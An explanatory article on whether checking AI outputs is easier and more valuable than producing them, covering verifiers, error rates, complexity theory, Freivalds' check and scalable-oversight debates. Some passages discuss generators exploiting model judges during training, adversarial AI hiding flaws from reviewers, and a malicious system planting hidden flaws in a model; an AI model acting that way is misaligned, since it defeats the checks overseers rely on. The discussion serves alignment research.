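# Verifiers and generators: whether checking AI outputs is easier, and worth more, than producing them

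## What generators and verifiers are, and the claim about them

In AI, a generator is a model or person that produces a candidate answer, such as a number, a computer program, a proof or a legal memo. A verifier is anything that judges the answer, such as a stored list of correct answers, a piece of software or a human expert. Some people claim that because checking is easier than producing, AI will master every task whose outputs are easy to check, and the checks that remain difficult will become the scarce and valuable part of the work.

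In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, an early example from OpenAI, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained two language models, a generator and a verifier, on grade-school maths. The generator wrote 100 solutions to each problem. The verifier estimated the probability that each solution was right, and the system returned the one with the highest estimate. This raised scores about as much as making the model 30 times larger would have.

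### How one model gives many answers

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The temperature setting controls how often less probable tokens come up. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable token, so repeated runs give essentially the same answer. At higher temperatures the runs diverge, because one different token early on changes the probabilities of everything after it. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) describes a prompt *x* as fixing a probability distribution over all possible responses, and each run as one draw from it.

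In one example problem from Cobbe and colleagues, Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for a party of six. Three people drink 3 sodas each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5. How many sodas are left? One run of the model may add 9, 8 and 5, subtract the total from 36 and answer 14. Another may leave out the last person's 5 sodas and answer 19.

Sampling many answers quickly raises the chance that at least one is right. If a generator solves a given problem on 5% of independent tries, the chance that at least one of 100 tries is right is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. Researchers call this chance the coverage. High coverage helps little unless something can pick out a right answer from the rest. Sampling also doesn't help with a problem that the generator never solves, so Dughmi and colleagues exclude such problems from their analysis.

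### What a verifier takes in and returns

In its simplest form, a verifier is a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns 1 for "accept" or 0 for "reject". Many verifiers return a score instead, as OpenAI's did. Dughmi and colleagues use "verifier" only for the check that settles whether an answer is correct. Each check uses resources, so they treat the score as a noisy hint, obtained with fewer resources, about which answers are worth checking. Others use the word more loosely. Kim's *Rethinking Verifiability* applies it to programs, trained models and people, and this broad sense is more useful for comparing them.

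A verifier often has what Kim calls privileged information, which the generator lacks. The simplest example is an answer key. A program extracts the final answer from the response and compares it with the stored one. Kim points out that without the key, checking the answer to a competition maths problem is almost as hard as solving it. With the key, checking takes almost no work, but its accuracy depends on the key and the comparison. A program that compares strings of characters may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. The key can also be wrong. In the problem about Tina's party, the printed solution adds a stray 3 to the sodas drunk and gives 11 as the answer, so a generator that correctly answers 14 is marked wrong. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of their problems contain serious errors.

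The usual verifier for a computer program is a set of unit tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes one way to build such a verifier. The team takes a past change to a public software project and separates the repair from the tests that came with it. The tests must fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. A model then gets the old code and a description of the problem, and the tests are run on its attempt to fix it.

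A proof checker works on mathematics written in a formal language. Lean, the best known, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, stresses that this guarantee covers only the formal statement. Someone first has to translate the problem into the formal language. If the translation contains assumptions that contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them, and Lean will accept a valid proof that shows nothing about the original problem. One audit in the survey found such vacuous statements among the faults in five benchmarks of formal proof.

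Where no answer key, test or formal language exists, developers use a learned verifier, a model they have trained or prompted to judge. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) show a language model two attempts at a task and ask it to rate each from 1 (incorrect) to 20 (correct). They average all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, because taking only the most likely score left 27% of comparisons tied. Such a judge reads a record of the work without testing it. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) have several AI agents do the testing. One derives the requirements from the task alone, without seeing the candidate's account of its work. Others propose checks, run them on the delivered files and audit the results. The agents return a verdict with the evidence for it. The verdict can be "not verified" when no reliable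 check was available.

The last kind of verifier is a person. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes to their code. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed the automated tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. The adjustment was large because the maintainers accepted only 68% of the 47 human-written changes that METR had mixed in, all of which the projects had previously adopted.

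No kind of verifier is best on every measure. The Qwen Team compare three kinds by cost, how much of the user's intention they capture, and how robust they are against a generator trained to satisfy them. Tests are cheap and fairly robust but capture only a small part of what the user wants. Model judges are also cheap and capture more, but a generator can exploit them as it improves. Expert reviewers capture intention well and are robust, but there are too few of them to review at the scale that training requires.

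### False positives and false negatives

A verifier can accept a wrong answer, which is a false positive, or reject a right one, which is a false negative. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of right answers it rejects.

Gupta and Joshi report both rates for two verifiers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A rule-based checker, which compares the final answer with a key, accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. A language model acting as judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Suppose that a generator gives 100 answers, 50 of them right and 50 wrong. At those rates, rounded to whole answers, the outcome is:

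| Verifier | Right, accepted | Right, rejected (false negatives) | Wrong, accepted (false positives) | Wrong, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 45 | 5 | 0 | 50 |
| Language model as judge | 42 | 8 | 17 | 33 |

Every answer the rule-based checker accepts is right. The judge accepts 59 answers, and 42 of them, about seven in ten, are right. That proportion depends heavily on how many of the generator's answers are right. On harder problems, where only 10 of the 100 answers are right, the same judge would accept about 8 right answers and 30 wrong ones, so roughly four in five accepted answers would be wrong. A verifier that seems tolerable on easy problems can therefore be close to useless on hard ones, even if its error rates stay the same.

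The two errors also have different consequences. When someone needs only one good answer out of 100, rejecting a few right ones does little harm because others remain. But if even one wrong answer gets through, the system may return it.

Which error is more common depends on what the verifier tests. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, rule-based checkers mostly rejected right answers in unexpected formats, while unit tests mostly accepted wrong programs. Model judges also tended to accept wrong answers, with exceptions. One trained scoring model accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. A single set of tests can produce both errors. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a popular collection of programming tasks, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests required details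 that the instructions never mentioned, so working code failed. Others covered so little of the requested feature that incomplete code passed.

These errors matter more when the verifier is used in training. In reinforcement learning, the generator answers a question several times, the verifier scores each answer, and the training process adjusts the model's weights so that answers with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely. Over many rounds, the generator moves towards producing whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives. Gupta and Joshi note this about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the version that uses an automatic check.

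### The argument in five premises

The claim that checking AI outputs is easier and worth more than producing them rests on a chain of five premises, and people who accept some of them reject others.

1. For many tasks, checking a candidate answer costs much less than producing one.
2. Where a check is cheap and accurate, developers can use it to select the best of many answers and to train the generator, so good answers become cheap to produce.
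3. The check stays accurate under the pressure that selection and training put on it.
4. Where checking stays costly, generators turn out more work than anyone can check.
5. The scarce check then earns more than the abundant answer, and its owner may be someone other than the maker of the generator.

Cobbe and colleagues assumed premise 1 when they described verification as a simpler task than generation. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gave the idea its usual name and examples such as sudoku, but noted that some claims take far longer to check than to make. The Qwen Team go further and argue that the relation is reversing for coding agents. They say a sophisticated candidate program is now easy to get, and confirming that it does what the user wanted is harder.

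Premise 2 gives the argument its force as a forecast. Wei predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), explains the mechanism as practice. A model can practise a task if it can start afresh each time, make many attempts efficiently and receive an automatic reward for each. O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* quotes Karpathy's slogan that the new kind of software "easily automates what you can verify", but cautions that verification might prove harder than training the models. A good verifier would have many correct solutions to find. When Kwok and colleagues pooled the attempts of every system on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench V2, a set of tasks that agents carry out on a computer's command line, the pool contained a correct solution to 98.9% of the tasks. Achieving that score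 would require a verifier that always chose a correct solution when the pool contained one.

Premise 3 often goes unstated, and it is probably the easiest to doubt. Cobbe and colleagues ran into the difficulty without training the generator any further. Their results improved as the verifier chose among more solutions, up to about 400 per problem, and then began to worsen. They attributed the decline to larger pools being more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier rates highly. The Qwen Team reject the premise outright for coding agents, arguing that no fixed reward stays effective as the generator improves. If they are right, even a check that takes little effort to run needs ongoing repair and replacement, which the first two premises don't account for.

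The economic half of the argument comes mostly from *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026), which models a cost of automation that falls as computing power grows and a cost of verification that stays high because checking takes human time. In *Surviving the AI Moatpocalypse*, Catalini draws the commercial conclusion that "value accrues to the verification last mile". Catalini sees two lasting ways to own that last mile: collecting data that nobody else has and employing the best experts in a field. A company can do either without building its own model.

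Premise 5 does not follow from premise 4 alone. Scarce checking commands a high price only if buyers insist on it, and they may prefer to go without. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI*, an account of the same research for the MIT Sloan School of Management, reports that companies produce more code than anyone can review and often release it anyway. Catalini and colleagues themselves expect competition to push firms towards using unchecked output. If that happens, people who check outputs might earn little even though checking is scarce.

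Premise 2 is about checks that take little effort, and premise 5 is about checks that take a lot. "Checking is easy" and "checking is valuable" are therefore claims about different tasks, and evidence for one isn't evidence for the other. A test suite that runs in seconds may make a generator far better, but anyone who has a copy can run it, so running it is unlikely to earn much. Catalini's essay already separates the two by defining verification as whatever part of the judgement is left for people after the automated checks have run.

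The line between the two sets of tasks moves, however. Catalini advises firms to record their experts' decisions and use them in the next round of training, so that the model can take over more of the work. Each time this succeeds, a costly check becomes cheaper and the task moves from premise 5 to premise 2. Firms may pay a high price for an expert's judgement partly because it helps make later judgements of the same kind unnecessary.

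## When checking an answer is easier than producing one

Premise 1 compares how hard it is to produce a good answer with how hard it is to check a proposed one. People noticed the difference long before language models. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces it to research on memory, where psychologists distinguish recalling a fact from recognising it, and to theoretical computer science, where it became the question of whether P equals NP. Only the computer-science version is stated precisely, and it supports premise 1 less than people often assume.

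### P, NP and witnesses

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. Computer scientists treat such algorithms as fast. Doubling the input's length quadruples the work for an algorithm that takes n² steps, while adding just one symbol doubles the work for an algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps.

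NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" has a witness, a piece of evidence that is not much longer than the problem itself and that an algorithm can check fast. One example is deciding whether some of the numbers in a list of 60 very large numbers add up to a given total. The list has more than a billion billion possible selections, and nobody knows a method that is fast on every such list. But anyone who has the right selection can prove that the answer is "yes" by showing it, because the checker only has to add the numbers.

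Every problem in P is also in NP, since a checker can ignore the witness and solve the problem from scratch. Whether every problem in NP is also in P was still unknown in late November 2026, according to The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026). Most computer scientists expect that it isn't so, which would mean that some answers are quick to check but slow to find.

John D. Cook, a mathematician and consultant, describes several kinds of witness in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*. Recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second. Proving that a large number is prime takes a lot of computation, but it can produce a certificate that others can check quickly. Some optimisation methods also produce a certificate that no better solution exists, so a phone can check a solution that a powerful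 computer found.

Even if someone proved that P and NP differ, we would learn little about typical tasks, because the definitions concern the worst case. An algorithm counts as fast only if it is fast on every input, so rare hard inputs can keep a problem out of P. Engineers routinely use programs called SAT solvers on logical formulas with millions of variables, although the underlying problem is among the hardest in NP. The same programs can fail on specially built formulas with a few hundred variables. The computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo used the name Heuristica for a possible world in which P and NP differ but the NP problems people actually meet are easy, and nobody has ruled that world out. The theory also covers only formally stated problems, which excludes tasks like writing a good legal memo.

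In October 2026, an OpenAI model proved in eight pages that Landau-Siegel zeros, hypothetical exceptions that number theorists had tried for decades to rule out, do not exist. Mathematicians then cut the proof to five pages, which an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, 2026) estimates an expert could check in a few hours. One theorem can't show that P and NP differ, because that question is about how work grows across an endless family of problems, but the article quotes the number theorist Jared Duker Lichtman as saying that proofs of this kind strongly suggest they do. The proof is a good example of premise 1, but it also shows that the gap depends on who is searching, because the model greatly reduced the effort of finding the proof without reducing the effort a person needs to read it.

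### Checking a matrix product

In the 1970s, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a check for matrix multiplication, and the work it saves can be counted exactly. Suppose A and B are matrices, tables of numbers, with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns each. Their product has a million entries, and the ordinary method takes about 1,000 multiplications and 1,000 additions per entry, or about 2 billion operations in total.

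Now suppose a program returns a matrix C as its answer for the product AB. The checker draws a random column r of 1,000 zeros and ones, computes B times r, multiplies the result by A, and separately computes C times r. If C is right, the two final columns agree. Each of the three multiplications takes about 2 million operations, so the check takes about 6 million.

A wrong C passes with probability at most one half. If C is wrong, the difference D = AB − C has a non-zero entry d in some row i and column j. The check passes only if D times r is zero in every row. With all the other entries of r fixed, changing entry j from 0 to 1 changes row i of the result by d, so at most one of the two choices can make that row zero.

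With twenty independent draws, the probability of accepting a wrong C is therefore at most 1/2²⁰, which is below one in a million. The draws take about 120 million operations, roughly a seventeenth of the number needed for the multiplication. A correct C always passes if the arithmetic is exact.

Checking saves more work as the matrices get larger. Multiplying two n by n matrices takes about 2n³ operations and 20 checks take about 120n², so multiplying takes about n/60 times as many operations as checking. The two take about the same number at 60 by 60, and for smaller matrices it takes fewer operations to do the multiplication again.

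The guarantee also depends on keeping the columns secret until the matrix has been chosen. It then holds against any wrong matrix, however cleverly chosen. Someone who knew all 20 columns in advance could easily construct a wrong C that passes, because each row of D has 1,000 entries to adjust and only 20 equations to satisfy. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) lists three requirements for a good verifier: its acceptances track the truth, it takes far less work to run than producing a candidate, and a generator trained against it cannot systematically earn reward for false claims. Freivalds' check meets all three as long as the columns stay secret. According to the same paper, verifiers this good exist today only in formally grounded domains such as proof checking, running programs and the rules of games.

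### Wei's three classes of task

Most work that people give to AI comes with no theorem about its cost. Wei sorts such tasks by rough comparison:

| Cost of checking, compared with producing | Wei's examples |
|---|---|
| Much lower | A sudoku; the code behind Instagram; questions from BrowseComp, a test whose answers can take hundreds of websites to find |
| About the same | The sum of two 900-digit numbers; some data-processing programs |
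| Higher | The factual statements in an essay; the claim that a new diet is healthy |

Some tasks, like the sum, offer no saving because a checker must at least read the answer, and adding two numbers takes little more work than reading them and writing down the result. Multiplying large matrices takes far more work than reading them, so checking the product can take less work than computing it. Wei's example of the diet, "Eat only bison and broccoli", takes seconds to propose but would take years to test on a general population.

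Wei's classification of Instagram as easy to check is debatable. A layperson can confirm in minutes that photos upload and appear, but not that the site stores passwords safely or will stay up when a hundred million people use it at once. How hard the code is to check depends on which requirement is being checked, so a task can't be classified until someone has specified what a good answer must do.

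People can also move a task into a class that is easier to check by preparing an answer key or test suite, as Wei notes. Sometimes preparation helps only partly. For the request "Name a Dutch soccer player", a checker with a list of famous players can confirm many answers but still has to look up the obscure ones.

Preparing to check answers takes work, and whether it saves time overall depends on how many candidates there are to check. If writing a test suite takes ten hours and reading one candidate program takes half an hour, the suite saves time only when there are more than 20 candidates. A developer who trains a model on the problem may sample thousands of attempts, which makes the preparation time per attempt tiny, but a client who needs one contract reviewed once would use the preparation only once. Wei's "verifier's law", which ties the ease of training to how verifiable a task is,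 therefore partly describes how much preparation developers have been willing to do.

### Wentworth and Christiano on the general rule

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, rejects premise 1 as a general rule in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. Wentworth thinks people who believe the rule have generalized from problems in NP, which by definition contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. He considers it much less impressive to claim that checking is easier than producing among problems where checking is easy.

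Wentworth's counterexample is the halting problem. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, since an empty program will do, but no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it stops. A commenter on the post offered a more practical example, the semiprime, which is a product of two primes. Anyone can make a huge semiprime by multiplying two large primes, but checking whether a number is a semiprime when you haven't been given its factors seems to require factoring it.

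In both examples the producer chooses one convenient object, while the checker must judge whatever object it is given, without an explanation. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments that a checker in real life can reject an object that is too hard to check. If Christiano asks for a pile of sand more than 6 inches tall and receives one of 6.0000001 inches, he can ask for a taller one. If he asks for a program that halts and receives one whose halting depends on a deep question in logic, he can tell the producer to try again.

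A checker who rejects borderline cases accepts more false negatives to get fewer false positives. Software analysers can do the same. A commenter on *Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible* points out that an analyser may answer "secure", "insecure" or "uncertain, please improve it", and that the halting problem rules out only an analyser that never has to answer "uncertain". *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, adds that programmers can write code that is easier for others to verify, as specialists in formal verification already do.

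Other commenters went further and said the checker should demand a proof. Whoever submits a program would also submit an argument that it halts, and the checker would send back any argument that was too hard to follow. For a semiprime, the proof is its two prime factors. This answers both counterexamples, but it requires the producer to supply a proof as well as an answer. The resulting claim, that checking is easier when the producer can explain its answer, is weaker than some popular versions of premise 1.

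Wentworth replied that sending back doubtful cases doesn't help against an adversary, who looks for cases that seem clear but are wrong, so the checker has to be right about every input the adversary might choose. Wentworth added that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and catching fraud is easier than committing it, only because the checker doesn't have to catch everything.

Christiano agreed that the attacker has an advantage, since the attacker needs to hide a flaw in only one place, while the defender must search everywhere. But he suggested that other AI systems could do the searching, because checking a reported security hole is usually easy even if finding it was extremely hard. He asked for an example of a vulnerability that is hard to confirm even after someone has pointed it out.

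Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such examples, so not having seen any was weak evidence. He thought juries often can't tell which lawyer has correctly exposed a fault in the other's case. Another commenter doubted this, because juries may be unreliable for other reasons, such as misunderstanding or ignoring their instructions. Christiano suggested looking at cases where the truth eventually comes out. For example, whoever writes a vulnerability report can prove the flaw is real by attacking the system, even if nobody can follow the report's reasoning. He had also looked at entries from a contest for innocent-looking programs that secretly misbehave, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone showed it to them.

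Christiano has the better evidence on reports of flaws, but his proposal still depends on some system finding and reporting the flaw. A lack of reports can mean either that the code is sound or that the search failed.

### "This flaw exists" and "there are no flaws"

Someone who claims that a program has a flaw can supply an input that makes the program misbehave, and anyone can run it to check. A description of the flaw is weaker evidence. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay on the security specialist Bruce Schneier's website, discusses an Anthropic model that finds vulnerabilities and cites research on similar models. That research found that a system that detects nearly every real bug also reports plausible-sounding bugs in correct code. If the reports come without working attacks, skilled people still have to separate the real bugs from the false ones.

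"There are no flaws" is a claim about every possible input. A program that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take around 10²² years. Dan Luu's *Testing v. informal reasoning* discusses the best-known statement of the problem, computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. A commenter on Wentworth's post made the same objection to Christiano's plan, arguing that a system that keeps pointing out problems for people to fix never gives them good reason to believe that none remain.

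Some claims that something doesn't exist do have short proofs. Suppose x and y must each be at least 2 and their sum must be at most 3. Adding the first two conditions gives a sum of at least 4, so no solution exists, and there is no need to try any values. For larger systems of linear conditions, a list of how many times to add each condition is the same kind of proof. Similarly, a formal proof that a program meets its specification covers every input at once.

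As with Lean, the guarantee covers only what the specification describes. *SoK: Guarantees in Software Security* (2024) compares "this system is secure" with "all swans are white", which one black swan can refute but no number of white swans can confirm. The paper argues that the same limit applies to formal verification, because its assumptions about the world are generalisations from past observation. A later version, *Guarantees in Security* (2024), concludes that people should in general assume that any sufficiently large software system contains exploitable flaws.

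Wentworth extends the point to ordinary goods in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. He believes most objects in his house are worse than they should be in ways buyers don't notice, so manufacturers have no reason to fix them. A chair may feel comfortable in the shop and cause a sore neck months later. One commenter objected that checking whether a chair is comfortable is still easier than building one. That is true, and it is all that premise 1 requires. But Wentworth is concerned that if a safe AI system must have some property that is hard to check, people can't safely delegate building the system, even if all its other properties are easy to check.

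### How questions help a weak checker

A witness is a single message from the producer to the checker. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier asks a powerful, untrusted prover questions based on random choices that the prover can't predict. This lets the verifier check some claims that something doesn't exist, even when nobody knows a short witness for them.

In the standard example, a prover claims that two networks of points joined by lines differ, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one network, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it started from. If the networks differ, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they are the same apart from their labels, the shuffled copy could equally have come from either, so the prover can only guess. As with Freivalds' check, a prover making a false claim would pass 20 rounds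 with a probability below one in a million.

The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that a fast verifier can, by asking random questions, check any answer that a computer could work out with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the computation would take an extremely long time. For example, it can check the claim that no selection from a list of numbers adds up to a given total.

The theorem applies to fully specified computations. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) explains that the theorem does not extend to computations that consult an outside source, which theorists call an oracle, and that no efficient method can verify all such computations. Human judgement can be the oracle. The paper's example of a task that needs oversight is deciding, from hundreds of pages of records, which laws a company has violated.

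Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, is one way around the limit. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge settles a small part of the dispute instead of redoing all the work. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) notes that debate avoids the limit by assuming one of the two systems is honest. That is a large assumption if people use debate because they don't know which systems to trust.

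*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) covers the more common case of one person questioning one model. In its protocol, acceptance depends only on the checks an answer has passed, each with a limited chance of letting a false claim through, so a persuasive manner doesn't help the model. Free conversation warrants caution because, in the experiments the paper reviews, judges were less accurate when they questioned a single model that was assigned the wrong answer half the time than when two models debated. Outside mathematics, it is hard to know how likely a false claim is to pass each check. Freivalds' bound of one half comes from a proof, and nobody has a similar proof for a lawyer's questions about a contract.

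### Leike's argument for overseeing strong AI

Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI and is now at Anthropic, made premise 1 part of a plan for AI safety in his 2022 essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. If evaluation is easier than generation, people can hand alignment research to AI systems and spend their time judging the results. They can also train AI assistants to help them judge. A person with an assistant would then have an advantage over a generator about as capable as the assistant, and could supervise work too hard for the person or the assistant to judge alone.

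Leike uses a wide range of cases to argue that checking work is easier than producing it. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play. Buyers can compare phones they couldn't build. Employers put much less effort into judging work than their staff put into doing it. The most quantitative case comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference that had separate committees review the same papers. Leike estimates that a paper takes at least 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet the committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject.

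The 77% agreement is less impressive than it looks, because NeurIPS accepts about a quarter of submissions, and two committees that each accepted a quarter at random would agree on about 62% of them. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees were right. Leike concedes part of this, saying that the evidence is about the task of getting a paper into NeurIPS and doesn't settle whether the papers advance knowledge.

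He also lists exceptions. Writing one's own signature is easier than judging whether a scribble is genuine, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than telling whether a block of data is an encrypted dog. When Leike repeated the signature example in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a recorded talk, an audience member pointed out that digital signatures work the other way round, since only the holder of a secret key can produce one but anyone can check it. Cryptographers designed them to have that asymmetry, which is a stronger version of Wei's point about preparation.

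Leike's own caveats resemble Wentworth's objection. Work an adversary designed to mislead may be much harder to evaluate than honest work. A malicious system could plant a hidden flaw in a model by controlling only the randomness used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know about that trick would miss it. Reviewers may also have to judge code without running it, in case it is dangerous, and Leike accepts that rewriting it from scratch could then be easier than finding the flaw. If a model is right but can't give evidence, he would discard the answer and accept the loss. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a discussion of an earlier version of the plan, thought this missed the main danger, which is that choosing research because it looks good to reviewers also favours research that fools them.

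By January 2026 Leike was more optimistic about alignment overall, but the part of the plan that relies on hard judgements had advanced least. In *Alignment is not solved* he reports that his team spent a good part of 2025 on "hard fuzzy tasks" and made little progress. He still calls overseeing models whose actions people no longer understand "an unsolved problem". He nevertheless expects to delegate alignment research, because he thinks experts will be able to read the work of an AI researcher about as capable as they are, and because several areas of the field now have measurable results.

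## Whether language models check better than they produce

A language model may check a solution badly even when checking is easy. Anyone can check a sudoku solution by looking for repeated numbers, yet many models judge such solutions no better than chance.

An early paper, *The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2023), argued that models are better at creating than at understanding. It compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with paid crowd workers on 13 language datasets. Each task had two versions, one that required writing an answer and one that required picking the right answer from a list. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one model beat the people at writing and lost to them at picking. Picking was much harder when the wrong options were subtle. GPT-4 chose the right summary of a document 100% of the time when the alternatives were obviously wrong and 19% of the time when they were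 subtly wrong.

The hypothesis holds for a task if a model understands less than a person who produces equally good work would. A model can therefore fit the hypothesis and still be better at picking answers than at writing them. West and colleagues found roughly this pattern with images, where accuracy was higher at picking than at generating, although different systems did the two jobs. The language scores for picking and writing are also hard to compare, because crowd workers graded the writing while picking was scored against a fixed answer.

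### The gap as a gain from filtering

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, put both abilities on one scale. They let J(f) be the average score of a generator f, such as the share of its answers that are right. A verifier g rates each answer, and a rule w turns the ratings into weights. The simplest rule keeps answers rated above a threshold and drops the rest. The generation-verification gap is the improvement this brings:

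gap(f, g) = J(f filtered by g) − J(f)

When f and g are the same model, the gap is the accuracy the model gains by discarding the answers it judges wrong. Suppose a model answers one question 100 times and is right 40 times. It then accepts 32 of the right answers and 18 of the wrong ones. Of the 50 accepted answers, 64% are right, so the gap is 24 points. If the model accepts every answer, the gap is zero, even when 90% of the answers are right and 90% of its verdicts are therefore correct.

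Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room left for improvement. In the example, it is 24 out of a possible 60 points, or 40%. The relative gap makes strong and weak generators easier to compare, since a model that is already right 99% of the time can gain only one point.

They measured both gaps on base models, which have had only their initial training on large amounts of text, and sampled 128 answers per question. On maths, the relative gap grew with the computing power used to train the model, provided the verification prompt was good. The smallest models gained nothing from nearly all verification methods, although they solved some of the problems. The gains were more uneven on 4-by-4 sudoku puzzles, where filtering raised the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model from 8.8% to 25.8%, while three smaller Qwen-2 models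 gained essentially nothing. On trivia questions, the gap stayed below one point at every model size.

Developers can try to make the gain permanent by training the model on the answers it has accepted. If the training works perfectly, the model in the example will be right 64% of the time, but it will give only answers that it would accept. If its verdicts never changed, filtering again would remove nothing, and the gap would be zero with 36% of the answers still wrong.

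In practice, the gap takes a little longer to close because verdicts vary from run to run and training is imperfect. In Song and colleagues' experiments, it fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. The answers also became less varied. Coverage rose when the models gave only a few samples per question but fell when they gave many, possibly because they were rejecting rare but correct answers. The gap can therefore close simply because a model has nothing more to gain from training on its own judgements.

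### Facts that models recognise but can't recall

*The Future of Facts*, by Tim Davidson, Anja Surina and Caglar Gulcehre, disputes the trivia result's suggestion that a model either knows a fact or doesn't. The paper separates three kinds of gap between checking and producing. A model with a factual gap can confirm that Paris is the capital of France but can't name the capital when asked. A computational gap arises in problems such as sudoku, where finding a solution takes more work than checking one. An aesthetic gap appears when a model prefers better writing than it can produce. Davidson and colleagues study the factual gap because they can score it objectively and trace it to particular training sentences.

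They imagine a user who either asks a model for a fact or proposes an answer for it to check. Let α be the share of the user's proposals that are wrong. Their measures are:

- Generation: U_G = the probability that the model gives the right answer
- Verification: U_V = (1 − α) × the probability that it accepts a right answer + α × the probability that it rejects a wrong one
- Corrected verification: U′_V = U_V − max(α, 1 − α)

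The correction subtracts the U_V a model would get by always giving the more common verdict, and it can change the conclusion. For basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 gave the final score correctly 50% of the time, accepted a right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. If half of the proposals are wrong, its U_V is 0.84, which is 0.34 better than guessing. If only one in ten is wrong, its U_V is about 0.81, and a program that always replied "correct" would do better, with 0.90.

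Davidson and colleagues apply the same rates to a dispute in which Alice and Bob disagree about a score and Alice is right. GPT 5.4 gives the right score about half the time when asked for it directly. When asked about each proposed score separately, it accepts only Alice's 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88), only Bob's 2.4%, both about 10% and neither 17.6%. These figures assume that the two verdicts are independent.

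For a model that judges its own answers, the paper replaces α with the model's error rate, 1 − U_G, and subtracts U_G from the resulting verification score to get the gap. This gap is less informative than Song and colleagues' measure. A model that is right 10% of the time and rejects all its answers gives correct verdicts 90% of the time, so its gap is 0.8, but filtering leaves it with no answers.

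To see where factual gaps come from, Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts that no model could have been trained on, such as that the drug Hoibalbali cures the disease Blue Striped Axzazari. They wrote ten sentences for each fact and trained eight models on them, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families. The models then had to name the cure, confirm the right one and reject a wrong one. Control questions, such as whether Hoibalbali cures malaria, tested whether the models had simply begun to accept the new word in any context.

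The models learned to verify the facts before they could produce them. The gap between the two abilities usually closed with more training, though it persisted throughout training in the smallest Phi-4 model. The training loss, the error measure that developers normally watch, did not show when the gap opened or closed.

The researchers next trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts. The models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off higher. In a separate experiment, the researchers changed the answer in every training sentence. The models switched to producing the new answer but still accepted the old one as well, which the paper calls a "multi-verse" state. No training sentence stated that the old answer was wrong, and real news reports often don't either. Verification therefore outlasted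 generation partly because the models kept accepting answers they should have rejected.

Davidson and colleagues couldn't control what commercial models had read, so they used public records from 2002 to 2024 with different amounts of press coverage: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, basketball scores and lottery numbers. For poorly covered events, the models could neither produce nor verify the facts. With more coverage they could verify them, and with still more they could do both. The averages over the three kinds of record, with the models set to low reasoning effort, were:

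| Model | Right answers produced | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% |
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 30% | 71% | 54% |
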